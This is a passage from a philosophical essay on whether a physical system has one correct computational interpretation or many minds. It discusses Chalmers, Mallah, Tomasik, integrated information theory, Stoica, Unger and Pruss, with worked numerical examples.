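Chalmers shows that an object needs little structure to meet these requirements. It needs a clock, which is any part that reliably moves through a series of new states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever it is set. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states stand for the run that actually happens. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that begins in a state the actual run leaves out, and further dial settings cover any states still missing. Every transition is then reliable, and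 every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart. Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

He concludes that automata without input are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind. They can only go through a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop, whereas a person would have done something different if the world had been different. Putnam had conceded that most rocks don't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because they don't take the right inputs or give the right outputs. But he thought that anything with the right outward behaviour would implement the automaton. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's argument, the first machine also implements the prime-tester. If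 so, functionalism is no better than behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave.

Chalmers answers that the lazy machine's inner states have to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, which Putnam's recipe doesn't ensure. He then again finds an easy way to satisfy his own requirement. If the machine has a dial and records all its inputs, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can interpret each of those states as the one the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. Two people who behave alike would then have the same mental states if both carried a dial and a video camera.

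Other philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton with the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, makes Bishop's worry more concrete. Suppose a complex program is conscious when it runs on a particular input. A programmer replaces its variables with the values they take on that input and then deletes every branch that the run doesn't use. The shorter program does nearly the same work on that input, but it could not have responded properly to any other input. Chalmers's view seems to imply that deleting instructions the computer was never going to reach could diminish an experience.

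Schweizer gives a different counterexample. A man follows a program by hand and flips a coin before each step, continuing only if it lands heads. It happens to land heads every time, and he writes down the right answer. Schweizer thinks the man has carried out the computation, though nothing made the sequence reliable. He distinguishes performing a computation once from fully instantiating a program, and only the second depends on what would have happened in other circumstances.

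Chalmers answers these cases for thinking by saying that a videotape of someone's life, or a wind-up toy, could go through the same sequence of states as the person without thinking, because thinking involves being able to respond in more than one way. It is less clear that feeling pain involves this ability. Chalmers mentions a version of this problem due to Tim Maudlin and says that it needs separate treatment. Anyone who hopes for a unique interpretation has a strong motive to keep the counterfactual requirement, since without it the recipe for the rock works again.

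### States with parts

Chalmers's considered solution is to describe minds with automata whose states have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of smaller states, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and the rule gives the next value of each item on the list. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate region for each item, and the regions must affect one another correctly for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A clock and a dial cannot do this, but a brain can, because its neurons are separate parts and each responds to many others.

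Chalmers points out that some false implementations still satisfy the definition. One example is a system with three regions, each of which copies the complete contents of all three at every step. Each region then holds enough information to be interpreted as whatever the automaton requires. But the system triples in size with every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that probably no physically possible system could implement a mind's automaton this way, though he would still like a definition that also excludes systems that are only logically possible.

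Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, describes a false implementation that uses a weighing scale and eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before and each with its own spot on the scale. The position of the pointer reveals exactly which weights are present. The weights stand for the digits of a binary number, and one can interpret each pointer position as "prime" or "not prime", whichever is true of the number. The scale satisfies the requirement of separate regions and gives the right answer for every combination of weights, so it counts as a prime-tester. The absence of a weight can even stand for 1 in some places and 0 in others, so on one such reading an empty scale has calculated that 17 is prime.

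In this example the interpretation does all the arithmetic. Mallah therefore limits the information that an interpretation can draw on, with two rules:

- The physical state that stands for an item must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except so far as the item's own value reveals them.
- It must not reveal the present values of the other items.

The scale breaks the rule about earlier values because the pointer's position shows exactly which number was tested, whereas a real prime-tester's answer of "not prime" does not. A clock and dial also fail, because everything about the run can be worked out from the two together. Mallah's rules also have the advantage of not mentioning space. Chalmers had already noticed that a computer with virtual memory may keep one item in different places at different times, so a rule that ties each item to its own region excludes some real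 computers.

Mallah accepts that his rules are too strict as they stand. A pointer's position might vary very slightly with earlier values even though no interpretation uses the variation, so he groups nearby positions together before applying the test. He also considers a grid on which exactly one square is lit. The row and column of the lit square seem independent, but both depend on the whole grid, so the rule about present values would exclude them. He therefore lets an interpretation use structure the physical system already has. These repairs are sensible, but each requires a judgement about which structure belongs to the system and which comes from the interpretation.

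### Few interpretations, but more than one

The strongest result of this debate is that most physical systems do not implement most complex computations, which does not establish that any system has a unique best interpretation. Schweizer distinguishes the claim that every system runs every program from the milder claim that no correct description of a system is privileged over the others, and rejecting the first does not refute the second. Chalmers says that a brain naturally implements many automata, depending on which part one considers and in how much detail. He thinks this is compatible with objectivity, because whether a brain implements a given automaton has a definite answer. Mallah gives the analogy of a ball that one person calls round and another calls rubber. Both are right, and neither property depends on who is looking. Oron Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*,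 argues that the main theories of implementation are consistent with a physically possible system that implements several complex automata at once.

The AND/OR gate shows that the constraints can leave a tie between interpretations. Its transitions are reliable, it would respond correctly to any inputs, and each wire is a separate region. A high output reveals that both inputs were high, but this is no more than the output digit reveals, whether that digit is 1 under the AND reading or 0 under the OR reading, so the gate satisfies Mallah's rules on both. AND and OR therefore meet every constraint that excludes the rock and the scale. Someone who wants a unique interpretation has to show either that the two are really the same interpretation or that one of them is better.

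### Structure without labels

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Kanai (2026) try to eliminate ties between interpretations by removing the labels that produce them. They grant that an observer chooses whether to call a voltage 1 or 0, and they agree with critics such as Lerchner that consciousness cannot depend on such labels. Lerchner argues that symbols exist only for someone who assigns them. But labels don't cause transistors to switch, and Shuqin Ma and Kanai hold that if consciousness depends on computation at all, it depends on organisation that stays the same however anyone labels it.

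They propose two conditions for a property of this kind. First, it must survive any relabelling that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, as the angles of a triangle stay the same when one swaps the *x* and *y* axes. Second, it must consist in a network of variables that constrain each other, and it must show in how the system responds to interventions on those variables. A strip of two metals that bends in the heat meets the first condition but not the second, since at this level of description it has only one variable. A lookup table that copies the outputs of a neural network also fails the second, because changing its stored entries doesn't produce the effects that changing the network's activity would. On their view, if consciousness is computational, meeting both conditions is necessary for it but nowhere near sufficient.

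Their condition about labels removes the tie between AND and OR. "The gate computes AND" stops being true when 1 and 0 are swapped, so it isn't an intrinsic fact about the gate. Under either labeling, one combination of inputs produces one output and the other three combinations produce the other, and AND and OR are two names for this pattern.

This is a good answer when interpretations differ only in their labels, and it may be all that a theory of experience needs. It is less useful for a theory of thought. The woman with the restaurant bill is thinking about numbers, and may be thinking that the total is wrong. If two interpretations ascribe different thoughts to her, removing the labels removes that difference. Ma and Kanai write about consciousness, and leave open whether relations to the environment also help determine what a system computes.

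Besides the choice of labels, Ma and Kanai distinguish two other choices in describing a system. The first is where the system ends, which variables to use and which interventions to consider. The second is the grain, or how finely to distinguish the system's states. Ma and Kanai say that the system's own dynamics can fix the grain once a scientist has made the other decisions. One measure they mention for this is effective information, which is roughly how much one learns about a system's next state, on average, from setting its present state.

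A small example shows how such a measure can determine a grain. A system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those same three states, and from state 4 it stays in state 4. Suppose someone sets each of the four states equally often, so that the next state is equally likely to be any of the four. Setting state 4 makes the next state certain, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Setting one of the others only narrows the next state to three possibilities, which gives log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The average is (2 + 3 × 0.415)/4, or about 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are counted as a single state, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and setting them equally often gives 1 bit. The coarse description is therefore more informative than the fine one, and no other grouping gives as many bits.

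But the result depends on how often one sets each state. Suppose someone sets state 4 half the time and divides the other half equally among states 1, 2 and 3. State 4 is then the next state half the time, and each of the others is next a sixth of the time. On the fine description, setting any state doubles the probability of each state that can follow it, which amounts to 1 bit. The coarse description also gives 1 bit, so the two descriptions tie, even though the system itself has not changed.

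Ma and Kanai concede this kind of dependence. They don't claim that a system selects its own boundary, variables or interventions, and they accept that different measures of grain can favour different grains. They reply that these choices, unlike labels, can be wrong, because a bad division of the brain into parts will predict effects that experiments fail to find. The choices can therefore be tested, but this doesn't show that the evidence favours only one. Two divisions can both yield true predictions, as molecular and pressure-based descriptions of a gas do. A unique interpretation requires some further fact that makes one of them the division on which the mind depends.

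### Natural properties

Lewis's preference for natural properties could supply that further fact. Suppose a speaker has applied a word only to emeralds and grass. It might mean "green", or it might mean "green if first examined before the year 2100, and otherwise blue". Both fit everything she has said so far. Lewis thought "green" is the better interpretation because green things really resemble each other, while things that satisfy the longer description need not. The preference rests on a fact about the world, so it doesn't require the speaker to have thought about the alternative. It also gives a reason to reject Putnam's state *a*, whose members have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during odd-numbered minutes.

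This view has an answer to Chalmers's doubt about an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Lewis took a few properties, such as mass and charge, to be perfectly natural, and thought that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of those few. The view doesn't need a sharp line, since naturalness comes in objective degrees. The main difficulty is that it requires accepting naturalness as a basic feature of reality, and not every philosopher will.

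Naturalness doesn't help us choose between interpretations of the gate, because high voltage is exactly as natural a candidate for 1 as low voltage is. It is more useful against contrived interpretations, like those of the rock and the scale. If we measure naturalness by the length of definitions, the proposal also raises the question of how to compare those lengths.

### Ranking by simplicity

Tomasik discusses a precise way to penalise contrived interpretations. One can define the Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an interpretation as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that takes a full physical description of a system and outputs the corresponding computational states. Tomasik suggests giving each interpretation a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus *K*, so that each additional bit halves the weight. An interpretation that looks up a separate meaning for every molecule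 in a wall needs an enormous program and so gets almost no weight. Tomasik uses the weights to decide how much different systems matter morally, but one could also use them to select the best interpretation.

Three interpretations of a system might have shortest descriptions of 10, 11 and 14 bits, though real descriptions would be much longer. Relative to the first, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/16. Dividing these by their total, 1.5625, makes them sum to one. In a different programming language, the shortest descriptions of the same interpretations might be 12, 10 and 14 bits long.

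| Interpretation | Length in language 1 | Weight | Length in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 bits | 0.64 | 12 bits | 0.19 |
| Second | 11 bits | 0.32 | 10 bits | 0.76 |
| Third | 14 bits | 0.04 | 14 bits | 0.05 |

The first interpretation is simpler in one programming language, and the second is simpler in the other. If a system's mind depended on the simplest interpretation, which mind it had would depend on the choice of language.

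A well-known result called the invariance theorem seems at first to prevent this. It implies that for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every description *x*,

|*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because one can always write a translator that lets programs in one language run in the other. The shortest description of *x* in the second language therefore can't be longer than the shortest one in the first plus the translator. The translator's length doesn't depend on *x*, so the same constant works for every *x*.

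But the theorem only limits how much each length can change. It doesn't guarantee that all lengths change by the same amount, which would preserve their order. In the example, the three lengths change by 2, 1 and 0 bits, which is consistent with a constant *c* of 2 bits. The first interpretation's description could get up to *c* bits longer and its rival's up to *c* bits shorter, so its lead is safe only if it is greater than 2*c*, or 4 bits here. It leads the second interpretation by only 1 bit. A translator between practical programming languages can take many thousands of bits, so leads have to be far larger to be safe.

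So simplicity is an objective reason to exclude an interpretation that needs billions of extra bits, provided that nobody designs a language specially to favour it. It isn't enough to choose between serious candidates that are about equally simple. A follower of Lewis could reply that there is a privileged language, whose basic words stand for the perfectly natural properties. This is the best reply, and it would remove most of the freedom in choosing a language. But one would still have to choose the language's logical vocabulary, its grammar and a code that turns its sentences into bits, and it is hard to see how physics could give a reason to prefer one code to another that makes some descriptions slightly shorter and others slightly longer.

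Even with a fixed language, the simplest interpretation might not be the right one. Tomasik notes that the simplest interpretations usually ascribe very simple computations. For example, one can divide any object's history into before noon and after noon, and interpret the object as a machine that moves from one state to the other. This interpretation is simpler than any that describes a brain as remembering or planning. Tomasik considers also rewarding interpretations that predict the physical details well, as scientists judge a theory by both its simplicity and its fit to the data. But he points out that over a long enough time the best interpretation may then simply be the laws of physics, which predict the details best but do not describe minds. A functionalist wants an interpretation between these extremes, and she needs a reason to choose a particular one.

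Behaviour can help us choose between interpretations. Tomasik imagines a learning machine that repeats an action after receiving the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, but later stops after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the machine gives up the action just when the rewards become larger. In two's complement, a common code for signed numbers, the first three are 3, 6 and 7 and the others are −1, −5 and −8, so the machine's behaviour makes sense. The signed reading is better for a reason that has little to do with the programming language, much as Lewis's principle of rationalization favours an account on which Karl has good reasons for what he does. Evidence of this kind might rule out nearly every rival interpretation if we could draw on a whole brain and its surroundings.

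### Whether the best can be sharp when better is graded

In *Online Papers*, Peter Godfrey-Smith describes his article on triviality arguments as extending those of Putnam, Searle and others. As Tomasik quotes him, he opts for "a gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations" among systems that have the right inputs and outputs, rather than a line between true and false implementations. A rock's states might realize an automaton very unnaturally and a brain's states quite naturally, with many cases in between.

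Even if naturalness comes in degrees, one interpretation could definitely be the most natural. Similarly, there is usually a definite fact about who is the tallest person in a room, although "tall" is vague. This is the strongest point in favour of the unique-best answer. It allows a functionalist to accept everything Godfrey-Smith says about degrees and still maintain that one interpretation is correct.

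Height is a single quantity, though, while the quality of an interpretation combines several, such as its simplicity and its reliability, and somebody has to weigh them against each other. Suppose that one interpretation scores 9 for simplicity and 6 for reliability, and another scores 7 and 9. If simplicity counts for a share *w* of the total and reliability for the rest, their overall scores are

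9*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 3*w* and 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 2*w*.

The first interpretation is better when *w* is above 0.6, and the second is better when *w* is below 0.6. If every reasonable value of *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the second is determinately best, although no exact value of *w* is correct. If the reasonable values run from 0.5 to 0.7, it is indeterminate which is best. A third interpretation that scores 5 on both counts is never best, whatever the value of *w*. Vague standards can therefore still yield a determinate best interpretation. A defender of uniqueness can hope that for ordinary human brains one interpretation wins by a wide margin.

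If a mind depends on the single best interpretation of a brain, a tiny physical change could alter that mind abruptly when two interpretations are nearly tied. Suppose one interpretation scores 0.501 and its rival 0.499. A slight change in the brain can reverse their order, and the mind would then switch to the states that the rival ascribes. Goff raises a similar difficulty for laws about consciousness. The switch is harmless only if close rivals ascribe nearly the same mental states.

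Exact ties leave no single best interpretation. A defender could say that a system in a tie has no mind, but then a healthy brain could lack a mind simply because two interpretations of it were equally good. She could choose one of the tied interpretations, but the choice would be arbitrary. She could also apply supervaluation and count as correct whatever the tied interpretations agree on. This third option is the most plausible, but it gives up the claim that a single interpretation is correct.

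The best interpretation of a system isn't always correct. If we rank interpretations that ascribe beliefs to a rock, one may come out on top, yet the rock doesn't believe anything. So the best interpretation also has to be good enough, which brings back a vague threshold. This can make it vague whether a system has a mind, but the ranking still settles which mind it has if it has one. The vagueness doesn't make it unclear whether a waking adult has a mind, because the best interpretation of a waking adult is presumably far above any reasonable threshold.

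### A theory that demands a maximum

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory builds uniqueness into its account of consciousness. Integrated information, or Φ, is roughly how much of a system's causal structure would be lost if one cut the system at its weakest point. A set of neurons has a value of Φ, and so does the same set with one neuron added or removed. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping candidates is conscious. If a group of neurons has a Φ of 12 and a slightly larger group that includes it has 11.9, only the smaller group has an experience. Ma and Kanai cite the postulate as a way for a system's dynamics to select a single grain.

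The theory isn't a form of functionalism as most philosophers understand it, since it ties consciousness to physical causal structure rather than to the program a machine runs. But it illustrates a serious commitment to a unique maximum. It also needs no vague threshold, because any maximum above zero counts as conscious, though this implies that some very simple devices have a little consciousness.

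Ties are still a problem for integrated information theory. Suppose three units, A, B and C, are in a row, and the two at the ends are exact mirror images in their states and connections. If A and B together have the highest Φ, then by symmetry B and C together have the same value. Both pairs contain B, so under the exclusion postulate they can't both be conscious, and nothing about the system favours either.

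Such symmetry may be rare in a warm, noisy brain, but Jake Hanson and Sara Walker have argued that ties also arise within the calculation of Φ itself. Several steps in the definition select the option with the largest or smallest value, without specifying which to use when options tie. They found that different choices can give different final values for the same system, often including both zero and a positive number. In such a case the definition doesn't determine whether the system is conscious at all. Kyumin Moon had earlier argued that the exclusion postulate can leave the quality of an experience undetermined in a similar way.

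The theory's defenders can add a rule for ties, such as comparing the tied candidates by a second measure, or disqualifying them all and moving to the next-best candidate. Either rule could give a definite answer for the three units. Disqualifying both pairs, for instance, might make the whole row the conscious system, even though it has less integrated information than either pair. But a rule added only to secure a definite answer is open to Porter's complaint about colour neurons, that one could have drawn the line elsewhere. It would need support from evidence about experience or from the rest of the theory.

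## Accepting a mind for every good interpretation

A theory needs a rule for breaking ties only if at most one of the tied interpretations can be correct. The many-minds view needs no such rule, because on that view there is a separate mind for each interpretation that is good enough. If the woman with the restaurant bill is thinking about the total according to one interpretation and about the weather according to another that is equally good, then her brain would have two thinkers. Asking which of them is *the* mind of that brain wrongly assumes that there is only one.

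Functionalists have some reason to take this seriously. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?*, Shagrir (2012) argues that Chalmers's constraints on implementation allow a physically possible system to have two different entire minds. He counts this against Chalmers's thesis that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, partly because it undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical. A defender of many minds can answer that any physical duplicate of the brain would have the same two minds, so the two together still supervene on the physical facts. Shagrir also thinks the result raises epistemological problems, which are harder to answer. For example, if both interpretations make sense of what the woman says, her friend can't tell which of the two minds he is talking to.

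### Stoica's coin program

The physicist Cristi Stoica argues that a computer with a mind would have an enormous number of them. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023), he starts with the relabeling that engineers do every day. The same circuit adds and subtracts, depending on how one codes negative numbers. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server can process encrypted data, and nobody who inspects its circuits can tell what the data are.

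He then proves a theorem about programs that keep their input in memory and run alongside a clock that never repeats a reading.

1. If the input has *n* bits, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, and each of them would start a different history of the machine.
2. These histories never merge, because each retains its own input. None of them returns to an earlier state, because the clock moves on.
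3. One can therefore swap two histories. At every step, one reads the state that belongs to the first input as the state that belongs to the second, and vice versa.
4. The machine's physical changes still match the steps of the program under the new reading, so a run on the first input is also a run on the second.

Stoica illustrates this with two friends who want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. His program gives each coin a plus sign if it goes to the first friend and a minus sign if it goes to the second, then adds up the signed values. A total of zero means the division is fair. He runs the program only on the division that gives every coin to the first friend, for which the total is 60. He then gets the right answer for every other division by decoding this one result with a different rule for each. For example, if the second friend receives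 the 25-cent coin and one of the 5-cent coins, the rule in effect subtracts twice their value from the total. This gives 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so the division is fair.

The decoding rule contains the values of the coins that change hands, so it seems to do the arithmetic itself, as in Mallah's example of the scale that tests for prime numbers. Stoica considers the related objection that decoding just undoes the calculation and repeats it for another division. He replies that the rule acts directly on the result, without those steps. But he also says that each division needs its own decoding, so the program doesn't solve hard problems quickly. If the other answers were already there in any useful sense, extracting them should have taken less computation.

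Stoica's reinterpretations meet the requirement about counterfactuals, since they cover every input the program could have received. They don't meet Chalmers's requirement of a separate region for each item, because the reinterpreted total depends on both the part of memory that holds the original total and the parts that hold the signs. Stoica rejects this requirement because a universal computer can run programs whose data are structured quite differently from its own parts, and he thinks a rule about structure would make universal computers impossible. This is a good reason for a liberal rule. But a universal computer needs only one workable code for each program it runs, so the rule could exclude most reshufflings and still allow universal computers.

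To extend his argument from numbers to minds, Stoica imagines that the server also runs an AI, which adds a personal note to each result. Seven reminds it of Snow White, and three reminds it of D'Artagnan. Clients encrypt their requests, and many different requests happen to have the same encrypted form, so the server processes them all in one run. Each client then decrypts the server's final state with a different key. One finds an AI that has been thinking about Snow White, and another finds one that has been thinking about D'Artagnan. Stoica concludes that a computer with any mind at all would have very many, none of which knows about the others. He extends the theorem to analog and quantum systems, and to brains, even though brains keep memories and never return to an earlier state.

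### Whether a coherent mind is evidence

If all this is correct, either a brain has a vast number of conflicting minds or thinking isn't computation. Stoica argues that thinking isn't computation by asking his readers to examine their own minds. Most people's beliefs are reasonably consistent. Nobody believes, for example, that she lives on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. But there are far more ways for a worldview to be inconsistent than consistent, and more still for it to be noise. If a brain has a mind for every reinterpretation and all of these minds are equally likely to be yours, your own mind would almost certainly be incoherent.

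He puts the argument in terms of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that minds are computations, and let *C* be the discovery that your own mind is consistent. Stoica takes *C* to be certain if *H* is false, because a mind that isn't a computation gets its data from the real world. If *H* is true, he gives *C* a minute probability ε. Then

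*P*(*H* | *C*) = ε*P*(*H*) / (ε*P*(*H*) + 1 − *P*(*H*)).

If ε were one in a million, someone who began by giving *H* a probability of one half would end up giving it a probability of about one in a million. Stoica thinks ε is far smaller, since it shrinks exponentially with the size of the brain.

The weak point is the claim that all the minds are equally likely. Stoica argues for this by noting that swapping any two of them leaves the brain's dynamics unchanged. But the swap preserves only which state follows which. It can turn a simple interpretation into one that takes billions of bits to write down, so someone who thinks simplicity matters has a reason to weight the two differently. They would still have to choose the weights carefully, because if each extra bit halves an interpretation's weight but also doubles the number of interpretations, the complex ones could together have most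 of the weight.

The calculation also counts against *H* only if we assume that every reinterpretation is a mind. A functionalist who accepts two or three good interpretations of each brain, all of them coherent, can expect to find herself coherent too. So the argument is a problem for the extreme version of the many-minds view but not for the modest one.

Stoica concedes that a consistent simulated mind could go through the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that it wasn't a computation, which he calls a "false positive". This doesn't refute his argument by itself, because good medical tests also give a few people false positives. But a patient exists before her test and could have had a different result. If every reinterpretation has a mind, then the coherent mind certainly exists, and it was bound to find itself coherent. Its discovery is improbable only if we treat that mind as a random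 draw from all the minds in the brain, and it isn't clear what would correspond to the draw.

Even without an exact probability, if nearly all the minds that seem to remember reading about computers and brains have memories that are mostly noise, someone who accepts the theory has little reason to trust the memories that persuaded her of it. Jesse Mazer (2001) raised a similar problem in a mailing-list post, *Re: 3 possible views of "consciousness"*. He was replying to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that any physical system implements every computation under some mapping. Many of those computations correspond to a brain like Mazer's that suddenly sees the world go haywire, and Mazer asked whether he should be worried. He thought such a view needs an objective probability for each interpretation to explain why experience is orderly, and he hoped a theory of consciousness would supply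 one. For example, if a universe contained 999 minds as simple as an insect's and one human mind, the chance of being the human might be well above one in a thousand. But he called this his "pet theory" and offered no way to calculate the probabilities.

### Billions of brains in one head

Stoica's many minds have different thoughts. If we also allow different choices about where a system ends, we get many minds with the same thoughts. Peter Unger's problem of the many concerns such choices.

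Unger (2004), in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, begins with a cloud whose water droplets thin out gradually towards its edge. Suppose one collection of droplets could be the cloud. Swapping a droplet on the far left for a different one on the far right gives a new collection that has as many droplets and is just as good a candidate. If there are forty doubtful droplets around the edge, and a candidate can include any twenty of them, there are already about 138 billion candidates. Each is exactly as good as the others, not a borderline case, so if any of them is a cloud, it seems that they all are.

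Brains also have unclear edges. Where there seems to be one brain, there are billions of collections of particles that overlap almost completely and work in the same way. Unger doesn't mind saying that he has billions of digestive systems, each digesting the same piece of chocolate, since this odd way of talking matters little. But he finds it incredible that billions of subjects should each be tasting the chocolate. Each would wrongly believe that nobody else on earth was having exactly this experience. If he confided in a friend, billions of thinkers would be confiding in billions of others.

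Unger suggests that dualism might help. If he is a soul that interacts equally with all these brains, they are all his brains, and there is still only one of him. Bynoe and Jones, in *Solitude without Souls*, call this an overreaction. They argue that the structure of Unger's solution solves the problem without the dualism, so people who don't believe in souls can use it too.

Defenders of many minds can instead accept that there are billions of them. Aaron Segal (2025), in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, finds the moral consequences shocking. On this view, if two patients need a kidney and are otherwise alike, we should give it to the one with more surface area, because she has more particles near her edge and therefore more overlapping subjects. Deciding to go bungee jumping would be as serious as if millions of other people would share the jumper's thrill and die with him if the rope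 broke. Risks and benefits both multiply, so the balance between them may often stay about the same. Segal makes this point about donating a kidney, but says it doesn't make the result more credible.

Luke Roelofs replies that, for moral purposes, we should count by "almost identity", an idea from David Lewis. When we say there are three clouds in the sky, we count things that overlap almost completely as one. If we count sufferers this way, the larger patient has no advantage. Segal answers that once someone raises the question, it is overwhelmingly plausible that we should count the subjects who really exist. I expect people to disagree about this, since we developed ordinary moral thinking without needing to distinguish the two ways of counting.

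Another reply uses supervaluation to bring the number of minds back to one. Every acceptable way of making the word "tree" exact picks out just one of the overlapping candidates, so "There is exactly one tree here" is determinately true, although no candidate is determinately the tree. Segal doubts that this works for consciousness. He says that even a dim or fuzzy light is a light, so "conscious" doesn't seem to have a range of exact meanings the way "tree" does. His case against the reply needs at least one of three assumptions: that consciousness has no borderline cases, that it doesn't depend on a thing's surroundings, or that his own thought "I" refers to one definite thing. A functionalist could reject all three, but she would then give up much of what made determinate minds seem obvious.

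### Three minds from two people

In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Alexander Pruss (2004) argues that functionalists miscount minds even when they start with separate people. He describes a mind as a network of boxes, each with inputs, outputs and internal states, including a broken state. For a functionalist, any other network with the same pattern of states and connections is also a mind.

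Suppose there is only one conscious person, A, and someone makes an exact copy, A\*, too far away for either to affect the other's thoughts. There should now be two minds. But Pruss defines a third system, A\*\*, as follows:

- Each box of A\*\* consists of a box of A together with its twin in A\*.
- The double box is in a given state when both of its halves are in that state.
- If the halves are ever in different states, the double box is broken, and A\*\* counts as dead.

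Because A and A\* always match, A\*\* goes through the same sequence of states as they do. By the functionalist's standard, it is a third mind, thinking the same kind of thoughts. The same reasoning applies to any selection from a larger group of copies, so three copies would give seven minds, and ten would give 1,023.

Pruss rejects several ways to get rid of the extra mind. A functionalist might say that a mind can't contain smaller minds. But suppose surgeons replaced a tiny part of Pruss's brain with a little person who reliably did the same job and explored the brain in his spare time. By functionalist standards Pruss would still have a mind, although it now contained someone else's. Another objection is that each double box is in two places, but when one computer emulates another, it may store the state of a single component on several memory chips. If the objection is instead that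 A\*\* has two unconnected halves, one can tie the inputs of A and A\* together so that they always see the same things, and their outputs so that they always move in the same way. Pruss doesn't think that making two people see and move in unison would create a third.

A and A\* might instead share a single mind, since they think alike. Pruss answers that their lives could diverge tomorrow, and there would then clearly be two minds. He thinks the number of minds today shouldn't depend on what happens tomorrow. He admits that his argument assumes deterministic boxes. If some boxes worked partly by chance, A and A\* could stop matching, and A\*\* would break down when neither of them did. A functionalist could avoid the argument by holding that every possible conscious mind has a random component, but Pruss sees no reason to believe this.

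The constraints from the debate about implementation don't obviously exclude A\*\* either. As long as A and A\* receive the same inputs, A\*\*'s transitions are as reliable as theirs, and "pair each part with its twin" is a short addition to an interpretation. One could require that the parts inside a box affect each other. But under functionalism, what goes on inside the boxes was not supposed to matter, provided that they do their job.

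A defender of many minds can accept all three without contradiction, and without making any determinate thought indeterminate. But they must also accept that creating one person creates two minds, so they can't appeal to common sense about how many people there are.

### Adding up the interpretations

One response to all this counting is to give interpretations weights. In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik proposes a formula for the moral value of a physical system *p*:

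value of *p* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*)).

Here *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation that *p* runs under interpretation *i*, *V* is the moral value of that computation, and *w* is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for any one system add up to one. They can depend on simplicity, reliability and whatever else makes an interpretation plausible.

Suppose that, of the three interpretations whose weights came from descriptions of 10, 11 and 14 bits, the first ascribes severe pain, with a value of −100, the second ascribes nothing that matters, and the third ascribes mild pleasure, with a value of 20. In the second programming language, their weights are 4/21, 16/21 and 1/21 before rounding.

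| Interpretation | Value | Weight in language 1 | Contribution | Weight in language 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −100 | 0.64 | −64 | 4/21 | −19.0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 16/21 | 0 |
| Third | +20 | 0.04 | +0.8 | 1/21 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | −63.2 | | −18.1 |

The system's suffering is more than three times as bad in one language as in the other, although nothing about the system has changed. This would be intolerable if the formula measured an amount of pain that didn't depend on the language, but Tomasik denies that consciousness is a deep fact about the world. He thinks there is only physics, and that "pain" is a label we apply to some physical processes, much as we apply "table" to others. His formula is an ethical rule for deciding how much to care, and someone who uses it can pick a language the way she picks her other values.

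Tomasik's formula therefore doesn't count minds. Suppose a brain has two equally good interpretations, each with a value of −100. If each has its own mind in pain, the total is −200. The formula gives −100, because its weights have to add up to one. Anyone who believes in many minds and wants to use these weights has to explain what they measure. They can't measure how strongly each mind feels its pain, because a mind whose interpretation ascribes severe pain is in severe pain, whether the weight is 0.64 or 4/21. They might be probabilities of being one mind rather than another, as Mazer wanted, but then the question about the random draw comes up again.

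The weights also don't deal with Unger's billions of overlapping brains in one head. The formula gives a value to one physical system at a time, and Tomasik counts any part of the universe as a physical system. Each of the overlapping brains therefore gets its own value, and the formula doesn't specify whether to add these values together.

Tomasik also sees a danger in rewarding simplicity. Doing so favours very simple computations, which occur everywhere in physics and could together outweigh all human beings. One could prevent this by assigning them little enough value, but Tomasik is also open to accepting the result, and with it the idea that suffering in fundamental physics might matter more than anything else.

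### When an interpretation is good enough

The many-minds view handles ties neatly, but it needs a threshold for how good an interpretation must be to have a mind. Suppose four interpretations of a brain score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, and that any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would be reasonable. The first two then have minds and the last doesn't, but the third has a mind on only some of these thresholds. The original puzzle therefore returns as a question about the number of minds, because nothing determines whether the brain has two or three.

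One reply is that a vague count of minds is harmless, just as it is harmless if nothing settles how many clouds are in the sky. The clearest facts also remain determinate, which is enough for most practical purposes. If the interpretation that scores 0.95 ascribes a toothache, then "someone here has a toothache" is true on every reasonable threshold, and so is determinate under supervaluation.

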